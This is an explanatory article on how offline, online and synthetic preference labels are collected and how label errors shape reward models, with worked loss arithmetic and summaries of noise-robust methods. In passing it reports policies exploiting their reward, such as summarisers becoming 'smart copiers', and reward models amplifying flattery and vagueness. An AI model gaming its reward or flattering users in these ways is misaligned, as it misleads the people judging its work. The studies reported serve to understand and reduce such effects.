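# Offline, online and synthetic preference data for training reward models

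## What a reward model learns from, and the three kinds of preference data

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of training in which a language model, called the *policy*, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the scores. The reward model replaces most human judgment, which is slow and expensive. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment on summarising text, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sampled two million answers from the policy during training but collected only about 60,000 human judgments, leaving the reward model to score the rest.

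Those judgments were choices between answers rather than numerical scores. Early on, Ziegler and colleagues had asked people for scores and found that they struggled to make fine distinctions consistently, while tests on artificial tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert reports that almost everyone still trains on comparisons. He also favors comparisons because a person or a model can often tell which of two answers is better long before being able to write the better one.

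### From a pair to a training signal

Lambert gives an example of preference data in *Lecture 2* of the same course. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Answer A names Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. Answer B says it is because of how light interacts with "the atmosphere and stuff". An annotator picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the label together make one preference pair.

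To learn from the pair, the developer needs an assumption that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength *p*, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the total, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network puts out any real number, positive or negative, so the strength becomes e^r, where *r* is the network's score. Divide top and bottom by e^r(A) and the formula shrinks to

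P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)).

Training then looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm and flipping the sign gives a quantity to minimise for each pair:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

In an invented example, the reward model starts out with the sky answers the wrong way round, scoring A at 0.4 and B at 1.2. The difference is −0.8, so the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training pushes A's score up and B's down. If the two scores end up swapped, the probability rises to 0.69 and the loss falls to 0.37. The strength of the push on the score difference is one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.69 to 0.31. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly therefore change it a lot, while pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin hardly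 change it. This is useful when the label is right, but a wrong label pushes the model hardest where it was most confidently correct, which is one reason label errors need separate treatment.

The formula contains only the *difference* between scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. One could even add a different constant for every prompt, since the two answers in a pair always share a prompt. The scale therefore has no natural zero, and a score of 1.2 does not by itself mean "good". (Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the average score of the original model's answers to 0 and the variance to 1.) The labels are relative too, and a preference pair cannot record that neither answer is acceptable. Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his book on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative, and both may be wrong.

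Reward model training usually ignores how strongly an annotator prefers one answer. Some early RLHF projects had annotators use an eight-point scale, from "A is far better" to "B is far better", then reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. Meta's Llama 2 team kept some information about preference strength by subtracting a margin inside the sigmoid, so that a strongly preferred answer had to outscore the other by more. According to Lambert, the Llama 3 team dropped the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

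The standard reward model is a language model with one extra linear layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. Developers typically train on the preference data only once, because a second pass tends to cause overfitting.

### From scores to a trained policy

With the reward model in hand, the developer stops asking people and starts optimising. The policy writes an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and the quantity that training tries to raise is

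R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)).

Here π is the policy, ρ is the original model from which training started, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from ρ. The penalty applies to answers that are much more probable under π than under ρ. It helps to keep the text varied and coherent. It also keeps the policy's answers close to the kind used to train the reward model, whose scores may mean very little for other kinds. Ziegler and colleagues optimised the policy with an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization. A simpler method, rejection sampling, generates several answers from the policy, keeps those with the highest scores and fine-tunes the policy on them.

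The policy gets good at whatever the labels favoured, sometimes with surprising results. In the summarisation experiment, the trained policies became what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant opening material. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written reference summaries. The labelling instructions penalised inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are rarely inaccurate. Some labellers may also have looked for copied text as a quick check on accuracy. The reward model had fitted its labels as intended, so it matters who gave those labels and under what conditions.

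### Three kinds of label

**Offline preference data** are comparisons made by recruited people following set instructions, outside the live product. The developer picks the prompts, chooses which answers to compare, writes the guidelines and can show the same pair to several people. For example, Ziegler and colleagues sent their labelling contractor, Scale AI, written instructions with about 100 worked comparisons, and had five different labellers answer 5% of the queries to measure agreement.

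An **online preference signal** is evidence that users of a deployed system leave behind while using it for their own purposes. It may be a thumbs-up, a retry, an accepted suggestion, a copied answer, a request for a human agent, an abandoned conversation or a written complaint. Nobody recruited these people or told them what to look for. Most of them saw only one answer, so the signal is usually not a comparison. Products occasionally show two answers and ask the user to choose. Lambert reproduces one such screen from ChatGPT, where the two answers were so similar in content that it is hard to see what anyone could learn from a preference between them.

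A **synthetic preference** is a label that comes from a model judge, a rule or the conversion of existing scores into pairs. Rules work where a program can check the answer. In mathematics, for example, a correct solution is preferred to an incorrect one. For an instruction such as "start each sentence with the letter g", the developer can prompt a model once with the constraint and once without it, then mark the answer to the constrained prompt as chosen. To convert scores into pairs, UltraFeedback, an early and widely used synthetic dataset, matches the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a randomly chosen lower-rated one.

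The three kinds of preference data differ in where the label comes from, regardless of who wrote the answers. *Preference Data and Reward Signals*, a chapter of a data-engineering handbook, uses another scheme, with one list for who does the judging (experts, ordinary users, models, rules) and a separate one for when and how the data arise. Sorting by the source of the label is practical because each source is prone to different errors. A contractor may make mistakes when tired, a user may judge impatiently, and a model may favor long answers.

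### The other meaning of "online"

In reinforcement learning, "online" has an older meaning that concerns where the answers come from, not whether the users are live. Ziegler and colleagues called their data collection online when they kept sampling new answers from the policy during training, sent them to labellers, and retrained the reward model on the growing set of labels (19 times after the first round). In their offline runs, every label concerned answers from the original model. They worried that a reward model trained only on those answers would misjudge the answers of a policy that had changed during training. This worry was justified for summaries of Reddit posts, where labellers preferred the policy from the online runs 71% of the time. Online collection made no real difference for the simpler task of continuing a story in a given style, where labellers split evenly on one style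 and 52 to 48 on the other.

Paid contractors following instructions produced all of those labels, so both sets of runs used offline preference data as defined above. The 71% is therefore evidence for using fresh answers, but not for using live users' preferences.

Later papers mostly follow the reinforcement-learning usage. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) uses "offline" for a fixed set of pairs sampled from the starting model and "online" for discarding the pairs at regular intervals and generating new ones from the current policy. *Modality-Balancing Preference Optimization of Large Multimodal Models by Adversarial Negative Mining* (2025) has a section headed "Online Preference Data", in which the current model answers about 2,000 multiple-choice and yes/no questions. These preferences are also synthetic, because a program rather than a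 person judges the answers by matching them against a key.

A more precise term for fresh answers is *on-policy*. A survey, *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), defines the term strictly, so that once training has updated the policy, answers from its starting version count as off-policy. The definition allows either a human or a model to supply the label. Lambert says practitioners use the term more loosely, counting answers from the current family of models as on-policy. The table uses the strict definition.

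| Evidence | Kind of label | Are the answers on-policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors compare answers from the current policy | Offline | Yes |
| Contractors compare answers saved from the original model | Offline | No, once training is under way |
| Users rate the deployed model while developers train its successor | Online | No |
| A program checks the current policy's answers against a key | Synthetic | Yes |

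### Cases that straddle the definitions

Public arena votes resemble both offline and online data. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote, a visitor writes a prompt and the platform draws two models to answer it side by side. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes how the visitor then chooses one of four options (A is better, B is better, tie, both are bad) and learns the models' names only afterwards. A careful laboratory would choose the same blind, side-by-side format, but the voters are whoever turns up, with their own prompts and no guidelines. These votes therefore belong with the online signals, though they are unusually tidy because every voter has two answers to compare. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who run the platform, report good agreement between the crowd's votes and those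 of expert raters. That counts in the votes' favour, but agreement about which answer is better doesn't make the "both are bad" votes usable as Bradley–Terry pairs. A developer who trains on arena data has to drop those votes or find another use for them.

The same data show why preference data are classified by their labels. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label 155,577 arena comparisons again, so the same texts had both online and synthetic labels.

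The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, a less typical case, holds 385,000 pairs of comments from 18 Reddit forums. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) describes its labelling rule, which prefers a comment if it was posted after the other and still has the higher score. Earlier comments have had longer to collect votes. If a comment from 9 a.m. has 40 points and one from noon has 65, the later comment scored higher despite having less time, so the pair is included. If the scores were reversed, the earlier comment's lead might reflect only its extra time, so the pair is left out. Real people cast the votes, but nobody was asked to compare these two comments, and a rule derived the preference from existing scores. The preferences are therefore synthetic, though they are based on human votes. Since people also wrote the comments, the answers are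 not on-policy for any model.

Complaints in chat logs fit two of the categories. A user writes "that's not what I asked", and a language model later goes through the log and marks the preceding answer as bad. The handbook chapter could support either classification, since it lists follow-up questions under online preference and the re-composition of logs under synthetic preference. It makes sense to use both tags, because the complaint is an online signal that misses users who left without complaining, and the label is a model's interpretation that may be wrong. A complaint also concerns only one answer, so a person or a model still has to supply a better one to complete the pair.

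### The recommended division of labour

Practitioners who have all three kinds of data tend to use each for a different purpose. *Preference Data and Reward Signals* recommends "offline as base, online as correction, synthetic for expansion".

Offline data is a good base because the team can control it. The team can choose the tasks, set how hard the comparisons are, check the work and build a reference set of carefully verified pairs, but it has to decide what "better" means first. Online signals are fresh and are the quickest way to notice new tasks or new kinds of user. They are also the noisiest of the three, since many users never give feedback, those who do are not typical, and the page layout affects what they click. The chapter therefore advises against using online signals directly as high-confidence training labels. It recommends that the team watch them for trends and send selected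 cases back to the offline annotators. Synthetic labels, each with a stated level of confidence, add volume and coverage, but they should not replace human and expert judgment where mistakes are dangerous.

This advice is plausible, but it rests on the general character of each source, not on a comparison of reward models trained with and without that source. Some existing practice also goes against it. Image generators such as Midjourney show users several pictures and, according to Lambert, fine-tune on their choices. This is direct training on an online signal, though a comparative one. The modest role for synthetic labels is also open to doubt. Lambert's *Synthetic Data & Distillation* reports that synthetic preference data perform about as well as human data in academic studies, yet the leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories may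 know of benefits that academic benchmarks miss, or they may be paying for human data out of habit.

The summarisation experiment complicates the remaining part of the recommendation, that correction should come from live users. In that experiment, the base data did go stale as the policy changed, but new comparisons from the same paid contractors fixed the problem. Live traffic can bring in prompts that nobody at the developer thought of, which contractors working from a fixed list of articles cannot. The recommendation also depends on whether live traffic can supply trustworthy labels, and judging that requires evidence about the errors in each kind of label and how those errors affect the scores.

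## How label errors change what a reward model learns

Two preference datasets with the same number of wrong labels can produce very different reward models. Random errors partly cancel out, so a reward model can still learn to rank answers correctly, though with less confidence. But if the errors consistently favour one kind of answer, the reward model learns to favour it too.

### Random flips

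In the simplest case, every label has the same chance *e* of coming out backwards, whatever the prompt and the answers. An annotator might click the wrong button, for example. If people prefer A to B with probability *p*, the dataset can record a win for A in two ways: someone preferred A and the label is right, or someone preferred B and the label came out backwards. Together these give

observed preference = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p).

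With p = 0.8 and e = 0.2, the observed preference is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap is the log-odds of the preference, log(p / (1 − p)), so the learned gap falls from 1.39 to 0.75. A still scores higher than B. The same holds for any flip rate below one half, because the formula rearranges to

observed preference − 0.5 = (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5).

At a flip rate of exactly one half the labels carry no information, and above it the reward model learns the reverse order.

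Flips shrink large score gaps more than small ones. The observed preference cannot exceed 1 − e, which caps the learned gap at 1.39 when e = 0.2. The gap for a 99% preference therefore drops from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for a 55% preference drops only from 0.20 to 0.12. If the score gaps shrink and β stays the same, the penalty for moving away from the original model has more weight relative to the reward during policy training.

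A minority vote, unlike a flipped label, accurately records a person's preference. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 40% of correctly recorded labels will favour B, and the reward model needs those labels to learn that the gap is small. Such votes can make up a large part of a dataset. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels drawn at random from Bradley–Terry probabilities differed from the noiseless labels. The trend that the paper's theory predicts still appeared, with a slightly looser fit, though the theory implies that the trend takes more comparisons to appear when labels are noisy.

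### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage by changing the loss. Write loss(y) for the loss on a pair as labelled, and loss(−y) for the loss with the label reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, use

corrected loss = [(1 − e) loss(y) − e loss(−y)] / (1 − 2e).

The correction works because the reversed losses cancel when it is averaged over the flips. With probability 1 − e the label is right, and the numerator is (1 − e) times the true loss minus e times the reversed loss. With probability e the label is wrong, and the two losses are swapped. The average is the true loss multiplied by (1 − e)² − e², which equals 1 − 2e, so dividing by 1 − 2e gives the loss the developer would have had without flips. Chowdhury and colleagues worked mainly on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on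 preference pairs without a separate reward model, but they show that the same correction applies to reward models.

The correction is right on average but makes each label's effect more variable, so training requires more data. Under the paper's assumptions, a developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many pairs to reach the same accuracy, where e is the flip rate. This is about 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times as many at 0.4.

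Label smoothing, an older remedy, uses the loss (1 − e) loss(y) + e loss(−y). Unlike the corrected loss, it adds the second term instead of subtracting it, and it doesn't divide the result. It keeps the model from becoming overconfident in any single label. But it amounts to applying the flip formula a second time, so in the example above it would shrink the learned gap further, from 0.75 to 0.44.

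Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses on a task where a small language model continued film reviews in a positive tone. A separate sentiment model supplied the true preferences, and the researchers flipped 40% of them. Policies trained through a reward model earned an average true reward of 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the correction, compared with 0.99 for clean labels. Smoothing helped despite the shrinkage, but when the researchers trained the policy directly with DPO, it did worse than the ordinary loss, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.88 at the end of training. The test suited the correction unusually well because the flips were uniform and the researchers knew their rate. With real data, a developer has to guess the rate or tune it on held-out labels, which may contain the same errors.

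### Experiments with flipped labels

The arithmetic suggests that random label flips should lower a reward model's confidence well before they lower its accuracy. Several groups have tested this by flipping labels on purpose.

In an early test, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*) flipped labels in four public datasets and trained four language models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. They report that performance holds until 30–40% of the labels are flipped, which is a generous reading of their results. With 30% flipped, the sixteen combinations of model and dataset kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Random guessing gets half the pairs right, so a percentage of peak accuracy understates the loss. For example, a model with a peak accuracy of 70% that kept 78.9% of it would be right on only 55% of pairs.

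Shen and colleagues also found that the probabilities behind the rankings moved towards 0.5 as the flip rate rose, as the formula implies. This reduced expected calibration error, which is the gap between average confidence and the actual rate of success, averaged over bins of predictions with similar confidence. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the error fell from 0.183 with no added flips to 0.086 with 30% of labels flipped. The noisy model was less overconfident, but that doesn't make it better at telling answers apart. For example, a model that always gives a probability of 0.5 has no calibration error if every test pair appears in both orders.

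In a newer replication, *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) measured the loss of confidence directly. Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a collection of 160,800 human-labelled pairs from Anthropic, after flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. Flipping 10% lowered the accuracy of the smaller model, DeBERTa (86 million parameters), by only 0.9 percentage points. Its average margin (the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's) fell by half at a flip rate of 16.3%. For Gemma-2-2B (2 billion parameters), the margin halved at 32.6%. By the flip formula alone, a perfectly fitted model would lose half its margin at 25% or sooner, so Gemma kept more of its margin than the formula predicts. Wu suggests that larger models are more robust, but this is only a guess, because the study tested just two architectures and trained Gemma three times at each flip rate.

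Label noise also made the scores depend more on answer length. The correlation between DeBERTa's scores and length was 0.16 without added flips and rose to 0.29 with 30% of the labels flipped. The flips were unrelated to length, but they weakened the evidence about quality, and the model relied more on length, which is an easy feature to learn. Random label noise can therefore give a reward model a systematic bias, which the flip formula does not predict.

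To see how this affects the choice of answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. The reward model trained without added flips then scored the picks. At 50% flips, selection was no better than random, as expected when the labels contain no information. Yet the scores from the model trained on 50% flips rose steadily as it chose from more answers, because the maximum of a larger set is higher whatever the scores mean. A developer watching only those scores would see apparent progress. The model that scored the picks was itself trained on HH-RLHF, so the results show a departure from that model's preferences, not directly from people's.

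Replacing labels with random ones introduces fewer errors than flipping them, because a random choice between two answers is right half the time. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which trains on graded rather than two-way preferences, reports that average accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the labels were randomised. With two-way labels, randomising half would be equivalent to flipping a quarter. Accuracy held up best on safety questions, possibly because it is clearer which answer people should prefer.

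### Errors that depend on the example

Annotators make more mistakes when the question is technical, the answers are long, or the two answers are close in quality. The flip rate therefore depends on the example, written e(x), and a single correction for the whole dataset will be too strong for some examples and too weak for others.

This kind of error can reverse the ranking of two answers as well as shrink the gaps between scores. Suppose the true score is 1.39 higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one, and 1.0 higher for a tidy layout than for an untidy one. Annotators can see layout at a glance and flip only 5% of those labels, but they flip 40% of the labels on correctness, which takes work to check. A reward model trained on comparisons that differ in only one of these qualities would learn a gap of about 0.24 for correctness and 0.89 for layout. If it adds the two together,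 it will score a tidy wrong answer above an untidy right one, although the true scores favour the right answer by 0.39. Both flip rates are below one half, so the model still ranks answers correctly when they differ in only one quality. It gets the order wrong only when one answer is correct and the other is tidier.

Wu tested how much the location of errors matters by flipping the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest margins (clear pairs) or the 30% with the smallest (close pairs). After the clear pairs were flipped, DeBERTa ranked 23% of test pairs differently from the model trained without flips. After the close pairs were flipped, it ranked 40% differently, nearly as many as after half of all labels were flipped at random. This is surprising, because wrong labels on clear pairs push the model hardest. Wu attributes the result to the reward model learning disproportionately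 from close pairs. Reversing every close pair is much harsher than a tired annotator's mistakes, but most of those mistakes would probably be on close pairs, so even a low overall error rate could be misleading.

One response is to estimate, for each pair, the probability that its label was flipped. The loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025), also designed for DPO, equals the ordinary loss when that probability is zero, gives the pair no weight at 0.5, and can train towards the opposite of the recorded label above 0.5. This method suits errors that vary by example better than a fixed correction does, but if the estimate is too high for an unusual but honest preference, the loss may reverse a correct label.

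### Errors that all point the same way

Unlike random errors, systematic bias does not cancel out. Suppose a judge always adds 1.0 to the score of the longer answer. If 60% of people prefer the shorter answer in a pair, the true score gap is 0.41 in its favour. The judge's bonus changes the gap to −0.59, so the judge picks the shorter answer only about 36% of the time.

More data doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the judge's preference, not people's. With 100 labels, the measured preference would typically land within 5 percentage points of 36%, and with 10,000 within half a point. The flip correction would make the estimate worse, because it would correct for a 20% flip rate that doesn't exist and lower the estimate to just over a quarter, even further from 60%. A held-out test set labelled by the same judge wouldn't reveal the problem either, since a reward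 model that had learned the bonus would agree with the judge's labels.

A reward model can also amplify a bias in its labels. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five surface features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user (sycophancy) and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to strengthen one feature at a time, then rewrite the results to remove that feature, so that both versions in each pair were model rewrites. Three people compared each of 100 pairs per feature, and four reward models trained on the Skywork collection, a widely used mixture of preference datasets, scored the same pairs.

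Across the five features, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. For jargon and vagueness, the figure was above 50%, which is worse than chance. A strong preference was not always a mistake, since the reward models chose the list-formatted version 89.5% of the time and most people also preferred it. Conflicts over formatting were the least common.

To look for the source of these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer had list formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. A reward model that copied this slight imbalance would add about 0.18 to the score for jargon. On the rewritten pairs, however, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Training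 seems to have turned small imbalances into strong preferences. The imbalances alone cannot prove this, because a jargon-heavy answer in natural data may also be more expert, and the annotators may have been rewarding the expertise.

The researchers then tried to remove the habits by adding new training pairs. In each pair, the original chosen answer was preferred to a version of the rejected answer rewritten to include the unwanted feature. This reduced conflicts with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%, with falls of 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length. But conflicts rose from 12.6% to 17.3% over list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% over flattery, because the new pairs penalized these features even where the reward models had not been overvaluing them. Average RewardBench scores barely changed, so a developer relying on that benchmark would have missed both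 the improvement and the overcorrection.

These percentages come from short English exchanges. The majority judgment of three people is also a noisy standard, so some of the 39.4% must be human error. But random error would not explain why conflicts were so common over vagueness and so rare over lists.

### Estimating the errors in existing datasets

Unlike in the flip experiments, where researchers knew which labels they had changed, nobody knows which labels are wrong in a dataset collected in the ordinary way. Estimates of label error therefore depend on finding labels that look out of place. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran this kind of check on five public datasets.

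| Dataset | Source of the labels | Labelled items | Flagged items | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP (Stanford Human Preferences) | People | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

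The flags come from Cleanlab, an open-source tool. It flags an example's label when a classifier that wasn't trained on that example confidently predicts a different label. The implementation appendix names Cleanlab but not the classifier, and a different classifier could raise different flags.

A flagged label may not be an error, because the classifier may be wrong, the example may be rare, or the annotator may have an unusual but sincere taste. The format of HH-RLHF may also cause false flags. Its 321,600 items are exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in its training set, which suggests that the classifier received each answer separately, labelled "chosen" or "rejected". Those labels are relative, so a poor answer can be chosen over a worse one and an excellent answer can be rejected for a better one. A classifier that looks at single answers could flag both labels even when they are correct.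 HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF have ratings on a scale for each answer, so splitting the answers into high and low makes more sense. At least part of the jump from 6% to 39% may therefore come from the format of the data, and the table is poor evidence that human labels are worse than a model's.

An unflagged label isn't necessarily correct either. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, the classifier can learn that rule and predict the judge's labels almost perfectly, so Cleanlab would find very little noise. It might even flag the occasional label that rightly favoured a short answer, and deleting those labels would make the bias stronger. Wu reports that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback went unnoticed for months after release, until people inspected the data by hand. Correcting the ratings changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. The estimates in the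 table therefore measure how predictable the labels are, which is useful for finding scattered mistakes but little help in finding a mistake that many labels share.

### Training without the labels that do not fit

Pan and colleagues use these estimates in a training method called SelectiveRM, which leaves out the labels that fit worst. It rests on optimal transport, the mathematics of matching one collection of things to another at the lowest total cost. Here one collection holds the answers with their recorded labels and the other holds the answers with the reward model's current predictions. The cost of a match is

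distance between the two texts + mismatch between the label and the prediction.

Ordinary training compares each label only with the prediction for the same answer. SelectiveRM can also match a label with the prediction for a similar answer, and it can leave some labels unmatched. A quota, κ, sets the share of the data to match, normally one minus the estimated noise rate. Suppose a dataset holds ten almost identical refusals of a dangerous request, nine labelled safe and one unsafe, and the reward model predicts "safe" for all ten. The nine "safe" labels agree with the predictions, but the "unsafe" label disagrees with all ten. With κ at 0.9, the method leaves that label out, so it has no effect on that training step. The method recalculates the matches at each step, so a label left out early can return later.

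For the main test, the researchers flipped 20% of the training labels in HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF, but not the test labels. The mean squared error of the reward model's predictions fell from 0.083 with ordinary training to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The advantage over the best rival method was much smaller, at 0.003, 0.001 and 0.005, and that rival had a lower mean absolute error on HelpSteer. Most of the gain came from leaving some labels out. On PKU-SafeRLHF, partial matching without the text distance reduced the mean squared error to 0.062, while matching everything with the text distance gave 0.072.

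Policies trained on the resulting rewards also became somewhat safer. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, rose from 72.7% with the ordinary reward model to 74.5% with SelectiveRM. On another benchmark of toxic requests, it rose from 21.7% to 26.8%. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, classified the answers as safe or unsafe, so these gains also depend on its classifications.

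The researchers did not test SelectiveRM on the datasets that seem to need it most. They chose three datasets because they looked clean, then added label noise. The highest flip rate they report is 20%, well below the estimates for HH-RLHF and SHP. They describe the added noise only by a flip rate for each class of label, although they designed SelectiveRM for errors that vary with the example.

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes a correct label is more likely than a wrong one to match the labels of similar texts. A judge with a consistent bias breaks that assumption because its labels agree with one another. Cleanlab then detects little noise, κ is close to one, and nearly all of the biased labels go into training.

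## Controlled human comparisons

Filtering cannot remove a bias that most of the labels share, so developers try to prevent errors while they collect them. The prompts, answers, instructions and annotators they choose can each reduce a particular kind of error, but this usually means spending more money or discarding data.

NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains 40,476 preference pairs produced by more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The pairs cover general questions, science, programming and 13 languages besides English. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) has a much smaller dataset of 972 judgments by people comparing answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. In each pair, one answer drew on stored facts about the person and the other did not.

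### Prompts and candidate answers

Wang and colleagues took their prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled separately within languages, topics and levels of complexity so that chance would not distort the mix. They also removed potentially unsafe material, so a reward model can learn little from the labels about dangerous requests. They replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies in each conversation with replies from other models to avoid using its text. A user's follow-up could then refer to a reply that was no longer there, although a check of about a hundred conversations suggested that this was rare.

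The two answers in each HelpSteer3 pair came from different models, drawn from a set of 17. Such answers usually differ in style as well as content, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) reduced this problem in the knowledge and mathematics questions of *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for models that judge answers about images. They had one model answer each question ten times, then paired an answer that reached the correct result with one that did not. They discarded 20% of the prompts because all ten answers were right or all ten were wrong.

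Similar answers are harder to compare. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), OpenAI's follow-up to the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, measured how often labellers chose the same summary as the researchers. Agreement ranged from about 65% when the weakest labellers compared two summaries from the same trained policy to about 85% when the best labellers compared a model's summary with a human one. A developer can therefore raise agreement by choosing easier pairs, but a reward model learns little from pairs it already ranks correctly.

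### Instructions and annotators

Without instructions, each annotator decides what "better" means. Stiennon and colleagues began by comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few labellers. They then wrote instructions that listed the qualities of a good summary in rough order of importance. New labellers went through paid training, in which they could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They wanted to avoid repeating the earlier experiment, in which labellers had rewarded copying. The process took a lot of the researchers' time, and it trained labellers to share the researchers' taste, which may differ from users' taste.

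Revising the instructions can make annotators agree much more often. In pilot rounds for Multimodal RewardBench, some annotators marked answers down over trivial doubts, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. Yasunaga and colleagues told them to look for major errors and omissions instead, and defined what counted as major. The share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 0.61 to 0.75, so some of the earlier disagreement had evidently been about how strict to be.

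The instructions also affect what the reward model learns. Wang and colleagues asked their programming annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code worked. A reward model trained only on those labels scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, which test only correctness, while one trained only on the science labels scored 66.7%. The programming labels may still be useful to a developer who wants readable code.

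The price of a label depends mainly on the expertise required. Participants in the memory study earned $14 an hour for a session of about 30 minutes with up to 15 pairs, or roughly 50 cents a judgment. Yasunaga and colleagues offered experts in mathematics and 30 college subjects $250 an hour. If an expert spent five minutes on an answer, one label would cost about $21 and three labels about $62.

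### Recording the judgment

HelpSteer3 annotators chose from six options, ranging from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no option for a tie, though they could mark both answers as invalid. Forcing a choice stops annotators from avoiding hard decisions, but it also produces arbitrary labels when the answers are equally good. Recording the strength of preference shows which labels are less reliable. In the memory study, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later. They chose the same answer in 34 of 46 cases (73.9%) when they had first called it much better, but in only 17 of 29 (58.6%) when they had called it slightly better. With only 29 cases, the lower figure could easily be due to chance.

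The researchers responded by training and testing on only the 291 clear preferences. This may have wasted useful data. Stiennon and colleagues found that including low-confidence labels improved their reward model, though less than high-confidence labels did.

Strength ratings also depend on who collects them. HelpSteer3 annotators working for Scale AI mostly called one answer "better", while those working for the translation company Translated more often chose "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators to give stronger judgments, or that Translated's prompts may have been easier.

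Written reasons take longer to collect, but they can reveal misreadings that a label alone would not. HelpSteer3 annotators explained each choice in 10 to 50 words. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers write down their understanding of each summary before they saw the original post, because a summary seems clearer to someone who already knows the story. Reward methods can also use written reasons. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators described what private information each answer leaked, and one of the paper's two reward methods uses these annotations directly to score new answers.

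Repeat labels help correct individual mistakes. In the summarisation work, taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. If every labeller had an independent 72% chance of being right on every pair, the majority would have been right 81% of the time. The smaller gain is unsurprising, since labellers tend to struggle with the same pairs and the researchers' own choices were uncertain. If the disagreements were all random flips, the improvement would reduce the number of pairs needed by about a third, but with three labels per pair, the total number of labels would about double. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair.

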